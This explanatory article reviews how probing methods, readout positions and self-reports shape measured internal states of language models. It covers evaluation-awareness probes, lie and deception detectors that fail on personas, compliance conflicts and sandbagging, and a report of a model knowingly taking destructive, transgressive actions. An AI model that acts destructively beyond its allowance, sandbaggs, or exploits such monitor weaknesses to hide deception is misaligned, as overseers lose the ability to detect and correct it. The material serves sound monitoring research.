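# How probing and measurement procedures shape the reported internal states of AI systems

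## What is a model's internal state, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Between input and output, the network computes millions of numbers. Researchers search these numbers for properties that the output may not show, such as whether the model represents a statement as false or a conversation as a test. An *internal state* is a property of these numbers while the model runs, as distinct from the text it produces. The term doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. For example, a chess program has an internal state that represents the king as in check, but people don't conclude from this that the program feels worried.

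Researchers measure a model's internal states by applying instruments to the numbers inside it or by asking the model about itself. Developers now use both methods to assess their models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in cases where the model had not put it into words. The welfare assessment in the same card drew on self-reports and on instruments for detecting emotion. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cited analyses of the model's internals as a sign that the model was aware that certain destructive actions were transgressive while it was taking them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability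 tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. On evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This difference matters to a safety audit only if it comes from the models rather than from the pipeline that measured them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running list for the token, the *residual stream*:

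stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. Each list is called an *activation*. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

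After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole input. Many researchers measure the activation there, while others average over all the tokens of a response. The choice of token and layer, called the *readout position*, can change what a researcher finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent true and false statements, and read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they read the final word instead, the main pattern in the data sometimes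 reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether or not they were true.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

A *probe* turns an activation into a score for a named property. The commonest sort is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by the matching number in a fixed list *v* and adds up the products:

s = h·v

The list *v* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is high when the activation extends far along it. What the score measures therefore depends on where *v* comes from.

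The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference of means*. A researcher collects one set of prompts that has the property and another that lacks it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same readout position. The direction is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second. Marks and Tegmark used true and false statements of fixed form, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the two sets used for evaluation awareness, in which one set's prompts state that the model is being evaluated and the other's read like ordinary use.

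Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built such probes for four affective concepts, including wellbeing. For wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. They also divided each coordinate of the difference between the two conditions by its variance, a correction the basic recipe omits. Gemma 3, one of the model families studied, concentrates much of its variance in a single coordinate, and without the correction the separation between happy and sad could collapse or even change sign.

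The usual alternative, logistic regression, searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature overlaps with truth in activation space, the regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The direction that best separates the examples then differs from the one along which the model represents truth.

Classifying a case from its probe score requires a cut-off, which researchers also choose in different ways. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) classifies a sentence as grammatical when its score is above zero. Other researchers put the cut-off halfway between the two classes' average scores. The *AUROC* needs no cut-off, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three positive cases score 5, 3 and 1, and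 two negative cases score 2 and 0, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the probe's direction reverses every ranking. The evaluation-awareness studies that Noël examined therefore report how far the AUROC is from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest.

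A high AUROC shows that the score separates the examples, but not whether the model uses the direction. Zhang and colleagues make this point by saying that decodability is not causality. One way to test for use is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream during a run and observing what changes. Martorell and Bianchi generated pairs of replies, steering the two in opposite directions along a probe, and asked a separate model which reply better expressed the concept. The judge picked the intended reply more often than chance for every model and concept, with accuracies from 0.63 to 0.97. This is decent evidence that the directions are related to affect as the models express it, though an accuracy of 0.63 is weak support.

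### Reading a middle layer through the vocabulary

The *logit lens* needs no labelled prompts. It takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last layer, multiplying it by the model's output matrix and applying softmax. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens might already show "Paris" near the top at a middle layer, and a researcher would take that as the prediction forming.

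The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the same way as the last layer, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared it with a "tuned lens", which trains a small translator for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave readable predictions from the same activations. A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that the earlier layers held no prediction.

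### Asking the model

A *self-report* is a model's answer, as text or a number, to a question about its own state. Collecting one requires no access to activations, so self-reports are the only option for most outsiders. The answer can be read in more than one way.

Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate, for example, how happy they were "right now, from 0 to 9". The simplest measure is the digit the model writes. The model also assigns a probability to each digit before writing one, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can compute the expected rating by multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 5.4. If the probabilities later move to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected rating rises to 5.45, but the most likely digit is still 5 and doesn't show the change.

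Martorell and Bianchi compared three ways of reading a digit from the same 32,000 answers: the most likely digit, a digit sampled from the model's probabilities, and the expected digit, which is the average weighted by those probabilities. The most likely digit took only a few values. For wellbeing, the expected digit correlated at 0.44 with the score of a wellbeing probe at the start of the answer, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for the sampled one. For impulsivity, the three correlations hardly differed, at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08. The correlation between a model's report and its activations therefore depends partly on how the researcher reads the report.

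### Reliability and validity

Two terms from psychological testing help sort out these difficulties. *Reliability* is how consistent a measurement stays when incidental choices change, and *validity* is how well it captures the property it is named after. A thermometer in direct sun may give steady readings at noon every day without measuring the air temperature.

A measurement can be reliable when one choice in the procedure varies but not when another does. The grammaticality study refitted its probes 100 times, each time on a different random sample of sentences. This tests whether the result depends on which sentences were sampled, but not whether it depends on the readout position or on how the sentence set was built.

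Validity is harder to check, because the labels may be ambiguous. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the criticism that a probe for truth might detect truth from a perspective other than the model's own, such as that of a speaker in the text. If every speaker in the labelled examples believes exactly the true sentences, "true" and "true according to the speaker" receive the same labels, so even a perfect AUROC on those examples would not show which one the probe detects.

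### Three ways a procedure shapes its result

A measurement procedure can select one of several possible readings, add content of its own, or change the state it measures. The following sections include examples of all three.

Selection is easiest to see with activations of only two numbers. Suppose two researchers each build a probe for "the model represents this as a test". Researcher A's test prompts have an average activation of (3,1) and the ordinary prompts (1,1), so contrast A gives the direction (2,0). Researcher B words the prompts differently and gets averages of (2,3) and (1,1), so contrast B gives (1,2). The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 2/(2 × √5), or about 0.45. The two probes now score two new activations:

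| Activation | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 |

The first activation looks more like a test under A, but the second does under B. Rescaling the directions to equal length does not change either ordering, and neither researcher has made an arithmetic error. Perhaps the first number in each activation tracks an exam-like format and the second tracks any mention of an observer. Then (1,0) is a quiz that mentions no observer and (0,1) is a casual chat that mentions a supervisor, and which of them is "more of a test" depends on what the researcher meant by the word. Both scores reflect something in the activation, and the choice of contrast determined what each one measures.

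This also happens in real models. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. A probe built from the first set would therefore tend to score false statements in the second set above true ones. The two sets shared a direction in LLaMA-2-70B, so the conflict does not always arise. Noël found that rewording the prompts could by itself reverse whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size.

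The researcher's choice of method also affects which direction is found, even when the data stay fixed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied models facing a conflict between a system instruction and a user's instruction, and derived a direction for the outcome by three standard methods (difference of means, the same with a correction for how the activations vary together, and logistic regression). The resulting directions were far from parallel, with average cosines, ignoring sign, between 0.022 and 0.296. Yet each method separated the two outcomes cleanly, because many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can separate the same examples. Those directions may give different results on a new kind of prompt or when used for steering.

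When a procedure supplies content, part of the reading would appear even if the activation held no such information. An order to output only a number from 0 to 9 can have this effect. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, the ten digits took on average 99.9% of the probability of the first answer token, so the format all but guaranteed a rating whether or not there was anything to rate. More complex instruments leave more room for this. The tuned lens trains its translators to match the model's final prediction, so a translator could in principle do a little of the predicting itself. A language model that describes another model's activations in words has far more scope to fill gaps with plausible guesses. Researchers can check for this by giving the instrument an activation that lacks the information and seeing whether it still gives the answer.

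Measurement disturbs a model's state mostly when it relies on self-report, because a question is itself input. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for a rating shifted the state their probes were tracking. Because attention only looks backward, a question at the end of a conversation cannot alter the activations of earlier tokens, but it does change the activation that produces the answer. A researcher who uses that answer to measure the model's state during the conversation is therefore measuring a later state that the question helped to produce.

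## Does a successful probe show that the model holds the concept?

A high score from a lie probe could mean that the activations contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest replies. It could also mean that the model uses this information to produce its output, or that the information concerns lying rather than something that merely accompanied the lies in the examples. Each claim can easily be true without the one after it, because a model may contain information that it never uses, and it may use information that the researcher has mislabeled.

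### Can a probe decode the information?

Researchers developed the standard checks around 2019 and 2020, mostly by probing for grammar in models that are now obsolete. Grammar was convenient because linguists had already labelled large amounts of text by hand.

Their main worry was that the probe might do the work itself. A flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling from activations that merely identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this was going on. They started from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. They then built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept everywhere, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model has a reason to represent this scheme, so a probe can succeed only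 by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it learned the random ones almost as well. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of network did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on the tagging task to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by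 only 0.1 points.

A model's layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes tagged words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise each word's tag.

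Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. In their setup, two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 possible tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability *p*, sending that tag takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The total must also account for the probe. The sender can either send the probe's weights or send the labels in blocks, with both people retraining the probe on all the labels sent so far and using it to encode the next block. The total is small if the pattern is simple enough for the probe to learn from a few examples.

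On ELMo's first layer, a network probe's accuracy was similar for the real tags (97.5%) and the random ones (91.9%), but the code was much shorter for the real tags (85 kilobits against 470). On the layer below, which does not yet use context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (163 kilobits against 267). Code length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe.

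A more basic objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A model computes its activations from the sentence and from nothing else that varies. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information about a property. If *T* is the property, *S* the sentence and *R* its activations, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

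where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could work back from the activations to the sentence, and the two sides are equal. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to lie probes. If a prompt orders the model to lie, the order is in the text, and it would be strange if no probe could recover it from the activations.

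Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because there is no difference in principle between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. They also objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They used their method to compare BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave more information in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical dependencies, it gave more in all 11, but by at most about 12%. Some of the part-of-speech differences were negative, which the theorem rules out, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there.

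I think this last result shows why the objection does not make probing pointless. Pimentel and colleagues themselves accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Code length is one way to define it. Ease matters because each later layer of the model, like a probe, can perform only a limited computation on what it receives.

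Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that activations cannot help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Researchers nonetheless still use controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity. But researchers now design the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a successful answer when patched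 into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they were detecting something besides position.

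### How the baseline sets the claim

A control task is one possible baseline, and the same probe can look impressive or redundant depending on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) is a clear example because it reports several baselines on the same data.

Mishra and colleagues studied physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. In one problem, the model must calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, but the prompt also includes the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the first version and the last. The researchers wrote 155 such sets of four prompts and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They labelled a set "sensitive"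 if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65, and half of the 140 sets in their main sample met this threshold. A linear probe predicted the label from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, with an AUROC of 0.760 on held-out sets.

| Baseline | Its AUROC | Probe's margin | What a reliable margin would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.26 | The activations carry some signal |
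| Probe on the input embeddings, before any layer | 0.567 | 0.19 | The layers add something to the input |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 | 0.11 | The signal is more than vocabulary |
| Classifier on the uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.03 | Activations are worth more than output probabilities |

The smallest margin has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study does not show that someone with access to activations could do better than someone who sees only the output probabilities. If Mishra and colleagues had stopped at the comparison with input embeddings, as many probing papers do, readers would have seen a margin of 0.19 and probably drawn a stronger conclusion. They recommend comparing a probe with the most easily obtained signal that could plausibly explain its accuracy.

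A probe for whether the model would answer correctly also predicted sensitivity, slightly better than the sensitivity probe did (0.766), though the sensitivity probe's AUROC was still 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part that correctness explained. When they held out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but this was not reliably different from the result with shuffled labels. An AUROC well above 0.5 may therefore still be within the range expected by chance.

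### Does the model use what the probe finds?

One way to find out whether a model uses some information is to remove it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a grammatical property in BERT, removed the direction the probe had found from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how much worse its predictions became.

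Deleting any directions from a model's activations can reduce its accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random ones for comparison. With intact activations, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the input included those words. Accuracy fell to 12.3% after they removed detailed part-of-speech information, but only to 56.5% after they removed random directions. Supplying the correct tags and retraining the prediction layer restored accuracy to 92.7%, so losing the tags was enough to explain the drop. A probe also detected the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction slightly better than before, at 94.2%, so the model's last step did not need it.

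Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected the model. Six properties are too few to prove that there is no relationship, but the phrase-start result shows that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't use.

The result of a removal test also depends on the procedure. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove information about grammatical dependencies, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting as many random dimensions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so the drop isn't decisive evidence that BERT uses that information. Information about where phrases end looked useless when the word BERT had to predict was visible, but slightly useful when that word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training. Removing the information then reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with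 57.3% for removing random directions.

Researchers have improved the deletion step of this test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer ones that aim to remove a property without repeated deletions. Both newer procedures removed the property more completely and distorted the rest of the activation less.

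Intervening on the model can also show that a probe has found only part of a mechanism. Mishra and colleagues disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part. On 20 strongly sensitive problem sets, this more than cancelled the fall in confidence, while random changes of the same size removed about 2% of it. They then steered the model along the probe's direction on stable problem sets. Sensitivity rose, but only 37% of the sets crossed the threshold, even with a push twice the probe's normal scale. The probe's direction affects the behaviour, but much of it seems to depend on something else. Disabling heads had no reliable effect in the two other models they tried.

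### Finding truth without labels

Researchers may mislabel even a direction that the model uses. This problem has been most persistent with probes for truth and lies, which researchers want to keep working when nobody knows the right answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. It then searches for a probe that gives each text a probability of being true and makes the following loss small:

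loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, they add up to 1, but the second term makes the loss 0.25.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would behave like this. On ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for answers taken from the model's output. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The most promising result came from a prompt that began with several wrong answers. It cut the accuracy of one model's output from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed able to recover correct information from the model even when the model's output imitated mistakes.

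Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. Let *h* be 1 if a question has some feature, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even therefore has the lowest possible loss.

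The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews that CCS could classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended on the random values its training started from. A more natural change had the same effect. When the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still followed it on the relevant examples.

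Other unsupervised methods failed in similar ways, which suggests that the consistency requirement had little effect on what CCS found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to a hidden assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge. That may be true for ordinary prompts, but it is not when the prompt includes a bystander who states an opinion.

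### What the labels record

Labelled examples remove this freedom, but researchers still have to decide what the label means. They often produce examples of a behaviour by instructing a model to show it, but the model does not always comply. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) examined 720 replies, half of which came from prompts that encouraged traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An AI judge found the encouraged trait in only 61.4% of the replies to those prompts.

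Shin then scored two detectors against both labels. The detectors were a probe on the activations of a small model reading the replies and a leading AI model that gave a yes-or-no verdict. The probe scored higher (0.804 to 0.718) when the label was the prompt that had produced the reply, but lower (0.690 to 0.811) when the label was whether the trait appeared. The reversal disappeared when the AI model gave a graded score instead of a verdict, but the gap between the detectors still changed by about 0.2 between labels. An AI judge also supplied the trait labels, which probably favoured the AI detector. Even so, a score for "detecting sycophancy" means little unless the reader knows which label was used.

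Lie probes face the same difficulty, since several are trained on examples in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest determines the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, on a case that separates truth from instructions. They wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three models answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, producing 8,916 responses.

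The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it says that the Earth is flat. This definition leaves open whether the model believes anything in the philosophical sense, but it is a sensible choice for a safety monitor because the user gets the same false information either way.

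In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then do well by detecting the persona prompt, since every false answer came with one. In the harder test, von Klinski and colleagues put the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. They also built a compliance test in which the correct answer disobeys a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The results for Llama 3.3 70B, as AUROCs, were:

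| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements without a chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
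| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column. But the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the same prompt, so it usually ranks them backwards. In the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes usually scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The exception had ranked answers backwards in the first column, so its success here is not reassuring.

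Models learn in training both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, and in most of the data used to train these probes, a truthful answer also follows the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, like some of the earlier ones, but added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the model could not both tell the truth and obey. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to address that problem. Its score of 0.976 on personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas.

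There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, one for how likely an answer is and one for what a persona believes. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, and nobody has identified what it was tracking.

### From one kind of lie to another

Training probes on more kinds of lies has so far not reliably solved this problem. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on outright fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of deception in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.14 at a shallow layer and 0.13 at a deeper one, so it ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies in about 87% of comparisons. Reversing the probe would fix this,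 but someone monitoring an unfamiliar kind of lie would not know to do so.

The information was present. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on the denials themselves, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, and it reached about 0.95. The readout position differs, so the comparison is not strict, but the result suggests that the original training examples were the problem.

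Moustafa and colleagues next compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of all three. The best training set depended on the test and the layer. At the shallow layer, omissions worked best for the dangerous-knowledge denials, and exaggerations worked best for a game in which the model must convince the user of something false about itself. The mixture was never the best. They did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact rankings may not hold up, but there is no sign that training on several kinds of lie is enough to produce a general lie detector.

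Restricting a probe to selected parts of the activation has worked better. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play and tested it on other forms of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred to the other forms. When they used labelled examples of the new deception in the search, about 15 components raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer.

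A monitor would not have those labelled examples, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. They showed a language model the role-play responses that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how widely it would apply. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading, a large improvement, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They did not test whether the probed model uses these components. With this method, what the probe can detect also depends on how another model understands deception, which may help but is one more way the procedure affects the result.

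In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instead chose components by comparing characters. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions while playing deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, found the three main directions along which the characters differed, and trained probes only on the activations' positions along those directions. They made a similar set for sycophancy. Across ten datasets, these probes generalized better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test data, although some did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on.

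Better transfer makes a probe more useful, but it doesn't show which concept the probe detects. A probe built from characters might detect that the model is playing someone devious, which would often coincide with lying. It might then miss a false statement from a sincere flat-earther, or flag a true one from a spin doctor. Placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did, would help show whether a probe detects the character or the lying. Mahadik and Skapars found that the sycophancy datasets formed two clusters with poor transfer between them, and they leave open whether such clusters are distinct states of the model or a product of how they built the axes.

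## How far do the prompts used to build a probe decide its reading?

Most of the earlier lie probes failed the compliance test because honesty and obedience went together in their training examples. Probes for evaluation awareness depend even more on the researcher's examples, because there is no independent way to verify whether a model takes a conversation to be a test. Researchers have to write prompts that present a task as a test, and there are many ways to word them. If a probe detects a general recognition of being tested, the wording should have little effect on its reading.

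### The standard evaluation-awareness probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes because asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test may suggest to the model that it is one. One of their training sets contains questions for Llama 3.3 70B, such as whether it is aware of being evaluated. Each question appears twice, once ending with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe is the difference between the mean activations at the two answers. A new prompt's score is the average of the probe's readings over all its tokens.

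The probes were tested on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment (ordinary use). Probes built from six training sets had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, each at its best layer. The model and the test prompts stayed the same, so the difference came from the training sets. The best probe was also trained on data from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which probably raised its score.

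Two later studies used the method to test whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Qwen 2.5 it went up and down. Manek also reported that the layer where the probe worked best moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones.

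### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël tested how much of such a result comes from the prompts. Noël used six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use (deployment), and combined each evaluation framing with each deployment framing to make 36 pairs. The task was byte-for-byte identical in every framing, so only the framing could make the resulting directions differ. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 test prompts, using the field's usual measure, the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

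The main analysis covers four sizes of Qwen2.5. The three pairs below all use the same evaluation framing, which describes a supervised trial whose transcripts go to human supervisors.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
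| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the first deployment framing, and that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

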